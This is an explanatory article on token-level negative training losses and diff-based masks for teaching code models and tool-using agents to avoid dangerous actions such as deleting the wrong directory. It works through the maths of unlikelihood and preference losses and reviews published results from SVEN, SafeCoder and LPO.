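# Finding which tokens make an agent's action dangerous

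## Why it matters which tokens of a tool call are penalised

An AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out the actions the model writes. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of this text has no effect outside the conversation, but tool calls can. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The software parses the call and runs it, which may send an email, make a bank transfer or delete a directory.

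At every position, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws the next token from this distribution, which researchers call the policy when they discuss training. To change the policy, they use an optimiser that adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Reducing the usual loss makes good text more probable, and developers use a negative loss to make unwanted text less probable.

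Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent should clear the application's cache with `rm -rf /srv/app/cache`, a Unix command that deletes a directory and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. Instead, it writes `rm -rf /srv/app/data` and deletes the customer records. If each directory name is a single token (real tokenisers sometimes split them), the two commands differ by only one token.

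The developers now have a record of the bad call and want to train the agent not to repeat it. They can apply a negative loss to the whole call or only to `data`. The agent has to write everything else in the call, from `rm` to the argument's closing quotation mark, when it does the job properly.

### How often the arguments are at fault

Most classifications of agent failures include wrong arguments. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments, and no agent behaved safely in as many as 60% of the cases. One of its ten failure modes is the use of incorrect parameters, such as file permissions that give the wrong people access. *ATBench* (2026) has a similar category for agents that pick the correct tool but give it wrong, unsafe or out-of-context arguments. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI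 Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, calls incorrect parameters the most common failure in executing a plan, but gives no count. Its examples are an email to the wrong recipient and a transfer to the wrong account.

The counts that exist are more modest. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 office and customer-service scenarios and sorted the errors. Invalid or missing parameters made up 4.5% to 16.6% of failures, depending on the model and the framework around it. Adding cases where the agent chose the wrong tool, which is also an error in a few tokens, raises the share to between 21% and 31%. The largest class, at 36% to 57%, was required calls that the agent never made, which leave no tokens to penalise. The benchmark also measures correctness rather than danger, so a date in the wrong format counts as much as a wrong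 account number.

The scores in *Agent-SafetyBench* are consistent with this. Agents were safe 63% of the time on average where the test designers expected wrong parameters, which is one of the better results. They were safe only 18% of the time where the danger was a call made without necessary information, such as an email to "John" when the address book holds several Johns. Such a call may also contain a bad argument, but the agent should have asked the user a question instead, and replacing a token in the address field doesn't turn the call into a question.

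Wrong arguments are a sizeable minority of agent errors, but the stronger reason to study them is that a small difference between a good call and a bad one can cause a lot of damage.

### Two negative losses and where they push

The negative loss that recurs most in this literature is the unlikelihood loss, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced to stop language models from repeating themselves. If $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to the token at position $t$, the penalty is $-\log(1-p_t)$. It is zero when the model would never write the token and grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches 1. A token mask $m_t$, one weight per token, sets where the penalty applies:

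$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t m_t \log(1-p_t)$$

The loss covers the whole call if $m_t=1$ everywhere, but only the directory name if $m_t=1$ on `data` and 0 elsewhere. In the original version of the loss, Welleck and colleagues penalised only tokens that had appeared earlier in the text or belonged to a repeated phrase.

The main alternative is to minimise the log-probability itself, which amounts to ordinary training with the sign reversed:

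$$\mathcal{L}_{\log} = \sum_t m_t \log p_t$$

Both lower $p_t$, but they differ greatly in which tokens they affect and how strongly. The difference can be seen in the logits, the raw scores $z_i$ that the model computes for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $p$ is the probability of the token that the agent wrote, its derivative is $p(1-p)$ with respect to that token's logit and $-p\,p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$.

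The chain rule gives each loss's slope with respect to the written token's logit. An optimiser moves against the slope, so the slope is the size of the downward push on that logit. The derivative of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to $p$ is $1/(1-p)$, so the unlikelihood loss has a slope of $p(1-p)/(1-p) = p$. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so the second loss has a slope of $1-p$. A third option, minimising $p$ directly, gives a slope of $p(1-p)$.

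The bad call contains a decision token that the policy almost never writes, with $p = 0.000001$. It also contains the closing quotation mark, which is nearly certain once the path is complete, with $p = 0.99$.

| Loss | Downward push on the written token | Rare decision token, p = 0.000001 | Closing quote, p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −log(1 − p) | p | 0.000001 | 0.99 |
| log p | 1 − p | 0.999999 | 0.01 |
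| p | p(1 − p) | 0.000001 | 0.0099 |

Without a mask, the unlikelihood loss penalises the quotation mark 990,000 times more strongly than the token that would destroy the data, so the agent would learn to write malformed tool calls long before it learned anything about directories.

A probability of one in a million can still matter, because an agent that faces the same choice ten million times would make the deletion about ten times. Tokens this unlikely also turn up whenever the bad call comes from a source other than the policy, such as another model or a human-written example.

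Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, ran into the punctuation problem when they trained models on mathematics. They prompted a copy of the model to reason carelessly and then trained the model away from what the careless copy favoured. Plain unlikelihood, they argue, is catastrophic for confident and trivial tokens such as punctuation and spaces, because the loss explodes there and the gradient is at its strongest. (The push on the logit itself never exceeds 1. The trouble is that so many tokens in a normal text sit close to that ceiling.)

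The remedy replaces the penalty with a bounded one, $1/(2-p)$, and adds a gate that weights each token by how much the careless prompt raises its probability. Tokens whose probability the prompt does not raise get zero weight. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

However, in a sample of 100 training questions, the gate still gave style tokens on average 2.6 to 3.5 times the weight of tokens that carried the mathematics, depending on the kind of negative prompt. That is better than the 5.4 times of a standard self-distillation loss, but the mathematical tokens should have received more weight than the style tokens. The gate also needed a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. When Pei and colleagues removed that term, training collapsed at around step 120.

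The bounded penalty on its own also does little for the rare token. Its push is $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$, which is about 0.0097 for the closing quote and 0.00000025 for the decision token. The quote is much safer than before, but the push on it is still nearly 39,000 times larger. Changing the shape of the loss can protect confident tokens, but identifying which unlikely token was the dangerous one takes a mask. The developers have to derive that mask from another source, such as the difference between insecure code and its repaired version.

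A mask is not enough either. With $m_t = 1$ on `data` alone, the unlikelihood loss no longer affects the quotation mark, but its push on the rare token is still one millionth. $\log p$ works better for such a token. One step of size 1 on the logits cuts the token's probability to less than 0.4 of what it was, while the same step with unlikelihood changes practically nothing. The drawback of $\log p$ is that its push approaches its maximum as the probability approaches zero, so the optimiser keeps penalising a token that the agent has already stopped writing.

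### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose that after `/srv/app/` the policy gives `data` a probability of 0.5, `uploads` 0.3 and `cache` 0.2, and that `uploads` holds users' files, which nobody can restore. The agent writes `data`, and the developers use a perfect mask, which applies the unlikelihood loss only to that token. Because probabilities sum to one, other tokens gain whatever probability `data` loses.

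The upward push on each other token $j$ is $p\,p_j/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.5$, the logits move in proportion to −0.5 for `data`, +0.3 for `uploads` and +0.2 for `cache`. After one step of size 1, the new probabilities are 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26, so the agent's most likely action is now to delete the uploads. Its total chance of a destructive command has fallen only from 0.80 to 0.74, even though the penalty was applied to exactly the right token. With further steps `uploads` remains the most likely token, because it gets a larger boost than `cache` each time. By the time the probability of `data` is close to zero, that of `uploads` is more than three fifths.

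Under a softmax, a negative update on any token other than the most likely one increases the most likely token's logit more than any other token's. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) contains a short proof of this.

Whether that is good or bad depends on the most likely alternative. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on its own wrong answers, with $p$ as the loss. The share of test problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.6% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that also uses the right answers. They attribute this to the lost probability going to other candidates in proportion to what the model already gave them, since a model that is already good at mathematics often ranks the right step second. They recommend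 the approach for models with a strong prior. An agent that ranks `uploads` above `cache` lacks one, at least on this question, and the penalty does not supply it.

When the penalised token is already very unlikely, the same mechanism produces what Ren and Sutherland called the squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026) derives from the softmax that nearly all the other tokens lose probability together and the most likely token gains what they lose. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a simple non-language classifier, where a penalty on an unlikely class moved the probabilities by only about three parts in a million. In the server example, this is harmless as long as `cache` is the most likely token. If the most likely token is a mistake, repeated penalties on rare tokens make the agent more likely to choose it.

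The standard answer is to also train the model on what it should have written, by adding the ordinary loss $-\log p$ for `cache` at the same position. This loss alone raises the logit of `cache` by 0.8 and lowers those of `data` and `uploads` by 0.5 and 0.3. Together with the penalty, it changes the logits by −1.0 for `data`, 0 for `uploads` and +1.0 for `cache`. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the safe command is now the most likely.

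One could also list every dangerous directory and penalise their combined probability. With three options, this is the same as raising the probability of `cache`, which is one minus the combined probability of `data` and `uploads`. On a real server, nobody has the full list, and a single safe example is much easier to find.

Most work on negative losses includes such a positive term. Welleck and colleagues trained on the correct next token alongside their penalty. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combined training on 50,000 correct solutions with a penalty on 50,000 confident wrong ones, and kept the weight of the penalty small because a large one destabilises training. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain in first-attempt accuracy came from the positive term. Accuracy was 20.2% with conventional fine-tuning,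 26.2% with the positive term alone and 25.6% with the penalty added. The penalty was mainly meant to keep the model's output varied.

### When the safe answer loses probability as well

Preference training is a popular way to combine a good and a bad example, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is its best-known form. The developer supplies a preferred and a dispreferred answer to the same prompt, and the loss rewards the model for widening the gap between their log-probabilities. This is attractive for the two `rm` commands because the opening `rm -rf /srv/app/` is identical in both, so its log-probability cancels in the subtraction. Other methods do more to spare shared tokens. At the position of the directory name, the pushes on the logits are +1 for `cache`, −1 for `data` and 0 for `uploads`.

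In practice the safe command often becomes less likely, even though that arithmetic implies it must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls as it should, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred answers. The gap still widens because the dispreferred answers fall further, and the lost probability goes to other outputs.

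The effect appeared even in the simplest setting, with a single prompt and one-token answers. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and raised the probability of tokens including "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

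This happens because a model cannot set its logits one by one. It computes each logit as the inner product of a vector that summarises the text so far and a vector that belongs to the token. Training shifts the summary vector, which moves every logit at once. In preference training, the shift goes in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. If the two token vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point towards tokens with an unrelated or even opposite meaning. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues found that similarity between the model's internal representations of the preferred and dispreferred answers predicts the damage.

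Their safety experiment shows how large this effect can be. They wanted to make models refuse harmful requests more often, and started with models that already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers per request and was trained with DPO towards the better one, with refusals always ranked above compliance. For more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

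Adding a separate term that raises the likelihood of the preferred answer prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike also prevented it, and raised the refusal rates further.

The second remedy, filtering out similar pairs, is awkward for tool calls. A dangerous call is best paired with a benign variant, a safe call that serves the same task and differs as little as possible, because a small difference shows where the danger lies. Filtering would remove exactly these pairs. They might not cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tested chat answers and found that the plain edit distance between two answers did not predict the effect, so near-identical wording does not prove that a pair is a bad one. Still, `data` and `cache` are both directory names that fit the same slot, which makes them worryingly similar to "No" and "Never". It is sensible to include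 an explicit positive term and to check during training that the probability of the safe call rises.

### Two meanings of "decisive"

Whether `data` is the token to penalise depends on which of two reasonable meanings we give to "decisive token".

A token is harm-determining if replacing it, without changing the rest of the text, would make the action safe. For example, replacing `data` with `cache` would keep the records from being deleted, so `data` is harm-determining.

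The other concerns the model. The token at position $t$ is pivotal if writing it makes the model much more likely to finish with the bad outcome. This means that $V_t - V_{t-1}$ is large, where $V_t$ is the probability of a bad outcome when the model continues freely from position $t$.

Now suppose the agent writes a plan before the command: "I will clear the biggest directory, which is data." The biggest directory on a server is usually the one with the live data, so suppose the chance of a destructive deletion rises from 10% before the word "biggest" to 90% after it. When the agent reaches the path in the command, the plan has already made `data` almost certain, with a probability of 0.99, so writing it barely changes the predicted chance of a destructive deletion.

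The pivotal token is "biggest". It is not harm-determining, because the server would still delete the records if someone changed it to "oldest" and left the command alone. The harm-determining token is `data` in the command, which is hardly pivotal. The pivotal and harm-determining tokens can differ even without a plan. With the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of a destructive command is already 0.8 before the agent names a directory, so writing `data` adds only 0.2.

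An unlikelihood penalty on `data` pushes the token's probability down almost as strongly as it can, because $p=0.99$, but it trains the agent to announce one directory and delete another. The faulty plan stays in place, and the probability moves to whichever token was second most likely. A penalty on "biggest" acts where the run went wrong, but the agent needs that word in many harmless sentences, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that a badly placed negative gradient can also change the model's predictions on inputs outside the training example.

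The two kinds of token also need different tests. Finding a harm-determining token involves editing the call and working out what the edited version would do. This requires a sandbox or a judge, but no further text from the model. The test for a pivotal token is to sample many continuations from successive points in the model's text and count how often they end in the deletion.

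## Comparing insecure code with its fixed version

When a dangerous text has a corrected version, the quickest way to find its harm-determining tokens is to compare the two. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on code. Open-source programmers publish their fixes for security holes, which provides many pairs to compare, and automatic analysers can check whether the programs a model writes are secure.

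### From security fixes to token masks

He and Vechev (2023) introduced this approach in *Large Language Models for Code*, with a method named SVEN. They took security fixes from GitHub and labelled each function insecure before the fix and secure after it. They assumed that the edited code determines whether the function is secure and that the rest is neutral. A diff, which aligns two texts and lists their differences, finds the edits, and the tokens inside them get weight 1 in the token mask.

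SVEN keeps the model's weights fixed and trains two short sequences of vectors, one for secure code and one for insecure code. The user puts the secure sequence in front of the prompt. On the changed tokens, the loss trains each sequence to make its own kind of code more likely relative to the other kind. On the unchanged tokens, another loss term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model. With CodeGen, a code model of 2.7 billion parameters, the share of secure programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3%, while first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval, a general coding test, fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

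A diff can compare code by character or by line, and the choice changes which tokens it marks. In one training pair, a function puts a user's text on a web page, and the fix wraps that text in a call to `markupsafe.escape`, which makes any malicious script in it harmless. The fix only adds characters, so a character-level diff marks nothing in the insecure version, while a line-level diff marks the whole line, including the parts that were fine. He and Vechev chose character-level masks for secure functions and line-level masks for insecure ones. This mixture worked better than using either level throughout, and putting weight 1 on every token did worst.

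*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training the model's own weights. Its method, SafeCoder, adds pairs of insecure and secure programs to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. The simplest example is a Python function that generates a key for RSA, an encryption method. The insecure version contains `RSA.generate(bits=1024)` and the secure one contains `RSA.generate(bits=2048)`, where 2048 bits is the recommended minimum. The programs are otherwise identical, so the mask is 1 on `1024` in the insecure program, 1 on `2048` in the secure program and 0 everywhere else.

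Each pair then contributes the unlikelihood loss on the marked tokens of the insecure program and the positive term $-\log p$ on the marked tokens of the secure one. At the position of the key size, these losses lower the probability of `1024` and raise that of `2048`, as the combined loss did with `data` and `cache`. Most pairs are more complicated than this one, and on average the changes cover about 9% of the tokens.

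Good pairs were rare. He and colleagues started with more than 145 million GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to a project). They kept the 150,000 whose message contained keywords for a known kind of vulnerability and that changed no more than 40 lines in two files. They then ran CodeQL, GitHub's security analyser, on the project before and after each commit. It could process only about 25,000, mostly because the others depended on missing libraries. In just 1,211 commits, CodeQL found a vulnerability of the given kind before the change and none after it. Two kinds of vulnerability dominated these, and rebalancing and cleaning left 465 pairs. GPT-4 wrote an instruction for each pair that described the task without mentioning security. The final training set also included the 803 pairs from SVEN.

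### What the mask contributes

He and colleagues removed one component of SafeCoder at a time and measured the share of secure programs in 60 test scenarios.

| Training | StarCoder-1B, % secure | Phi-2, % secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9 | 69.9 |
| SafeCoder without the 465 new pairs | 74.1 | 69.2 |
| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| SafeCoder without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0 | 79.0 |
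| Full SafeCoder | 92.1 | 90.9 |

Removing the masks lowers the score substantially, by 12.2 points on one model and 10.6 on the other. But training on the new pairs without any localisation still gives more than half of the improvement over ordinary tuning on StarCoder-1B, and about half on Phi-2.

Accuracy on HumanEval, a test of general coding, was slightly higher without masks, at 20.1% against 19.4% for StarCoder-1B and 47.1% against 46.1% for Phi-2. The arithmetic for the closing quotation mark suggests it should have fallen. Every token before the first change appears in both programs after the same text, so it gets both losses. Their sum, $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so training pushes the model to be unsure about these tokens. Accuracy probably didn't fall because He and colleagues mixed in 5 to 12 times as many ordinary training examples, which raise the probability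 of those tokens again. Developers who train on pairs alone shouldn't expect the same protection.

SafeCoder's main weakness is that it hardly generalises to kinds of vulnerability that were absent from its training data. On these, the share of secure programs fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B and barely changed for CodeLlama-7B (49.3% to 50.4%) and Phi-2 (63.3% to 62.8%). Only Mistral-7B clearly gained, from 57.7% to 67.4%. SVEN had done somewhat better, raising the share from 53.4% to 77.1% on four unseen kinds, though only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another thirteen.

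### A preference loss on the changed tokens

Localized Preference Optimization (LPO) applies the same kind of mask to preference training. Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, start from SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model and divides the log-probability of each answer by its length. If $y^+$ is the secure program, $y^-$ the insecure one and $|y|$ the number of tokens in a program, LPO computes the margin

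$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m^+_t \log p(y^+_t) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m^-_t \log p(y^-_t)$$

and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma) - \alpha\sum_t (1-m^+_t)\log p(y^+_t)$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss rewards the model for making the changed tokens of the secure program more probable than those of the insecure one, by a margin that $\gamma$ sets. The last term, a regulariser, is the ordinary training loss on the unchanged tokens of the secure program, with a small weight $\alpha = 0.05$.

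The pairs are synthetic. GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 of them from descriptions of 431 kinds of weakness, each with an insecure program, a fixed version "with minimal change" and a short explanation. The model first learns from the explanations and the secure versions by ordinary fine-tuning, and LPO follows. These are the results for StarCoder2-7B, with the share of outputs that contain at least one security issue on the benchmark SecurityEval and first-attempt accuracy on a coding test:

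| Training of StarCoder2-7B | Insecure outputs, % | Coding accuracy, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on secure versions | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then the preference loss without masks | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then LPO without the regulariser | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then full LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |

Without masks, preference training added nothing to fine-tuning. This result is much starker than SafeCoder's, and the division by length may partly explain it. A token that both programs share enters $\Delta$ with the coefficient $\beta(1/|y^+| - 1/|y^-|)$, which is zero only if the programs are equally long. Secure versions tend to be longer (20.4 lines on average, against 17.8). When they are, the coefficient is negative, so the model can widen the margin by making the shared code *less* likely. If the secure version has 120 tokens and the insecure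 one has 100, the coefficient on each shared token is a fifth as large in magnitude as that on a changed token in the secure version, and there are many more shared tokens. Shared tokens after the first change don't cancel even when the programs are equally long, because different text precedes them.

The versions scoring 32.0% and 11.4% differ in both the mask and the regulariser, because the regulariser has no tokens to act on when every token has weight 1. The mask's own effect is the change from 32.0% to 8.0%, the result with the mask but no regulariser. The mask makes the code far more secure but lowers coding accuracy by about 11 points. Hasan and colleagues found that models without the regulariser drift towards code that doesn't parse or makes no sense, which an analyser can count as secure, so some of the improvement from 11.4% to 8.0% may be spurious.

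LPO generalised better than SafeCoder. Hasan and colleagues removed every kind of weakness that appears in two of their benchmarks from the training data and retrained StarCoder2. On SecurityEval, 16.6% of the retrained model's outputs were insecure, compared with 11.4% after training on all the data and 56.3% before training. On LLMSecEval, the figures were 18.5%, 12.6% and 65.8%. They attribute this to the breadth of the data, because many of the 431 kinds of weakness overlap and a model that learns one partly learns related ones. The overlap also means that the held-out kinds may not have been entirely new. Training on explanations may also have helped, so the generalisation can't all be attributed to the mask.

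*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on LPO. It uses SVEN's 803 pairs to train one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer insecure code. It then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts 1.5 times the second copy's. Across six models, this raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points, and by 2.0 to 39.1 points on unseen kinds of vulnerability.

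They chose LPO for this after comparing the two sets of weight changes. After plain fine-tuning, the "secure" and "insecure" changes pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.77 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one), as expected if both copies mostly learnt the code the programs share. With LPO, the similarity fell to between −0.52 and −0.73 for four models and stayed near zero for the two StarCoder2 models. However, the two LPO runs use the same preference loss with its sign reversed, which pushes the weights in opposite directions even without a mask, so the result fits the idea that masks isolate what makes code secure but doesn't prove it.

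*DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs without a diff mask. It trains a small network that reads several of the model's internal layers and scores each token, with a loss that widens the gap between the average scores of the secure and insecure programs. This raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's programs that were both secure and correct from 69.6% to 80.8%, while SVEN reached 70.5%. It is hard to say which method is best because results differ between reruns. For SafeCoder on this model, Huang and colleagues measured 52.7% and Wang and colleagues 77.9%.

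### How diff-made masks go wrong

A diff between insecure code and its fixed version often includes changes that have nothing to do with the vulnerability. When He and Vechev inspected existing collections of security fixes by hand, they found one commit that only renamed a directory. An earlier project had collected it because the commit message contained the words "path" and "fix". Other commits repaired a real vulnerability but also cleaned up unrelated functions. To test how much this matters, they trained SVEN on all 15,207 pairs from the commits in those collections. SVEN did worse on both security and coding accuracy than when trained on their 803 hand-picked pairs, and training took about 19 times as long.

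SafeCoder's automatic filter catches the renamed directory, because CodeQL has to find a vulnerability that the commit removes. The filter can still let through unrelated changes, because CodeQL checks the commit as a whole and the pipeline then makes a pair from every function the commit changed, whether or not that function was vulnerable.

Many fixes are also large. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark for coding agents from 186 vulnerabilities in real projects. The fixes average 29.9 lines over 1.6 files, and the longest is 263 lines. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that most fixes are local, citing PatchDB, a collection of security patches that are mostly one or two lines long. Both can be right, because the benchmark includes only fixes that came with new tests, and programmers probably write tests more often for bigger changes.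 A limit like SafeCoder's 40 lines keeps the masks cleaner but leaves the vulnerabilities that take more work to repair out of the training data.

Synthetic pairs have the same problem, even when the prompt asks for minimal change. In one pair from Hasan and colleagues, a function downloads a web page over an outdated encryption protocol and doesn't check the site's certificate. The fixed version corrects both flaws, but also adds a ten-second timeout, a block that catches errors and a printed error message. The diff marks all of these changes as relevant to security. Across the dataset, the masks cover 15.6% of the tokens in insecure programs and 26.1% in secure ones, which suggests that GPT-4o often added more than the fix required. The model being trained then learns to prefer error handling along with encryption. After training, Hasan and colleagues noticed that some models wrapped simple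 code in needless error handling.

A worse problem is that the "safe" version may still be insecure. Analysers found a security issue in 37.4% of GPT-4o's first attempts, either the original flaw or another one. Training on these pairs left 30.7% of StarCoder2's outputs insecure, compared with 11.4% for the final dataset, so the faulty pairs removed nearly all of LPO's advantage over fine-tuning. Hasan and colleagues showed GPT-4o the analysers' reports and let it try again, which cut the share of faulty versions to 12.7%. Deleting the versions that were still faulty made hardly any difference (11.7% insecure outputs). Three rounds of revision reduced the faulty share to 9.4% but made the trained model slightly worse, because GPT-4o had begun to over-engineer the code.

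Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, gave several open-weight models 21 short vulnerable programs to fix and collected 131 attempted repairs. In 77% of them, the insecure pattern was gone and the expected secure pattern was present, which counted as success. Another 16% removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one. For instance, a program might stop hashing passwords with MD5, a weak hash function, but store them as plain text instead. A scanner that looks only for MD5 would pass this program, and a diff would mark `md5` as the bad token and the plain-text storage as the good one.

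The models did better when a repair replaced existing code than when it added a missing check. Most repairs of database queries that were open to injection succeeded, since these have a standard replacement. But only two of seven repairs stopped a Python program from serving files outside its directory, and none of three validated the target of a redirect. These samples are small. Rashidi also scored the repairs by searching for text patterns, so some of the 16% may be valid fixes that the patterns didn't cover.

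Finally, a diff can put the mask on the wrong tokens even when the pair is perfect, because token boundaries don't always follow the meaning. Suppose a tokeniser splits numbers into digits. Python's standard diff library, `difflib`, which both SafeCoder and LPO use, then aligns the 0 and the 4 in `1024` with those in `2048` and marks only the 1 and the 2 as insecure. This does little harm here, because the first digit determines which of the two key sizes the model writes, and that digit is marked. But the 0 and the 4 count as neutral only because both numbers happen to contain them in the same order.

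Changing one letter can also make the tokeniser split a whole word differently. SafeCoder and LPO compare tokens, so they mark every token that differs, including any letters in it that stayed the same. A character-level diff avoids this, but it needs a rule for tokens that have only partly changed.

For tool calls, an empty mask is the more serious error. Suppose the correct path is `/srv/app/data/cache` and the agent writes `/srv/app/data`. The safe version contains every token of the bad one, plus `/cache`, so a diff marks nothing in the bad call. The agent's mistake was to write the closing quotation mark instead of a slash, but the diff matches that mark with the one at the end of the safe path. Marking the first position where the two versions differ, whichever has the extra text, repairs the mask. That doesn't help when the missing item is an entire step, such as a question to the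 user.

### Writing a benign variant of a tool call

The disk-cleaning agent ran `rm -rf /srv/app/data`, and the developers want a safe counterpart. The cleanest way to get one is to copy the agent's call, keep its spacing and option order, and replace only the path. The prompt and everything the agent wrote before the call should also stay the same, so that the path is the only difference between the two versions.

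The variant also has to complete the task. Deleting `/srv/app/tmp` would spare the customer records, but if that directory is empty, the disk stays full and the fix is only partial. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of tool-using agents, counts a next action as safe if it breaks no safety constraints and still leaves a way to complete the task. To apply this definition, the developers can run both calls on copies of the server and check that the bad one deletes the records, and that the variant keeps them and frees enough space.

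Often the safe call comes from elsewhere, perhaps from a run in which the agent got it right or from a stronger model. Then a raw diff is a poor tool. Compare these two calls to a shell tool:

`{"command": "rm -rf /srv/app/data", "timeout": 30}`

`{"timeout": 30, "command": "rm -r -f /srv/app/cache"}`

Comparing the raw text turns up moved arguments and differently spelled options as well as the one difference that matters. The developers should instead parse both calls first and compare the arguments by name. The timeouts are equal, which leaves only the command. Splitting each command the way the shell does gives the same program and the same two options, but a different target. The developers should then find the target in the original text and put weight on its tokens.

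For secure code, the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) suggests a similar move from comparing text to comparing syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure. Comparing structure is much easier for tool calls, because the software already has to parse every call to run it.

Within the target, the weight belongs on the first token that differs, not on the whole name. Suppose the dangerous directory is called `userdata`, which the tokeniser splits into `user` and `data`, and the safe one is still `cache`. The model gives `user` a probability of 0.3 and then gives `data` 0.95. An unlikelihood loss on both tokens pushes down `data` more than three times as hard as `user`, although the choice of directory was made at `user`. If the loss suppresses `data`, the agent still starts the path with `user` but ends it with something else, which may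 be a directory that doesn't exist or one that matters even more.

For near-identical calls, SafeCoder's loss is a better starting point than LPO's because its positive term acts on exactly the changed token of the safe version. LPO's regulariser covers only the unchanged tokens, so no term in its loss directly keeps `cache` from losing probability along with `data`, which happened to similar answers under DPO. LPO also divides by the number of tokens, so its settings depend on length. The initial push on a single changed token is ten times as strong in a 20-token call as in a 200-token program.

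Tool calls also differ from programs in that the same argument can be safe in one environment and dangerous in another, which may be the most important difference. A 1024-bit RSA key is too weak in nearly any program, so a model can learn a general rule from a few examples. The path `data` is dangerous on this server but may be the right one on another, where it holds last year's temporary files. An agent trained only on pairs in which `data` is wrong could learn to avoid the word. To prevent this, the training data can include tasks where `data` is right and the alternative is wrong, so that the model has to check what the directories contain. SafeCoder failed on kinds of vulnerability it hadn't seen in training, which suggests that pairs about directories won't teach an agent much about email recipients and that the training data should cover many types of argument.

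Computing the diff takes a fraction of a second and requires no output from the model. Most of the work is in building the pairs. SafeCoder analysed tens of thousands of projects to get 465 examples, and SVEN required inspection by hand. Pairs of tool calls should take less work, since each pair needs one edit, by a person or a model, and a test run of both versions. But someone has to build the sandbox, and the bad outcome of a bank transfer or an email is harder to detect than a missing directory.

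A limited search found no study that trains an agent with masks made from the parsed arguments of a bad and a good tool call. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) comes closest. It compares several ways of training tool-using models on negative examples, including unlikelihood, DPO and another preference loss. The preference losses contrast a chosen and a rejected continuation of the same opening text. *AgentTune* (2026) weights the loss on agent transcripts, giving tool calls twice the weight of reasoning and prose because a malformed call is a more serious failure. But it gives every token in a call the same weight, whether the token is part of a path or a bracket.

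Even a careful comparison of arguments can leave several candidates for what made the action dangerous. If the agent emailed the wrong file to the wrong person and the safe version corrects both, the diff marks both the file name and the address. The address may have been harmless on its own. To find out, the developers would have to change one argument at a time and check what each version does.

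## Replacing arguments and asking a monitor or simulator

Suppose the agent emailed a client the payroll file instead of a meeting agenda, and sent it to the client's general inbox instead of the contact person's address. The developers can replace the payroll file with the agenda, leave the wrong address alone, and have a judge score the result. A judge is anything that gives a tool call a danger score from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous), such as a set of rules, another language model or a sandbox. The developers then go back to the original call, correct only the address, and have the judge score that version. Each edit needs only one score because the agent doesn't have to write anything new.

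The same test works on single tokens. If $D(x)$ is the danger score of the call $x$, and $x_{t\leftarrow r}$ is the same call with the replacement $r$ at position $t$, the effect of the token at that position is

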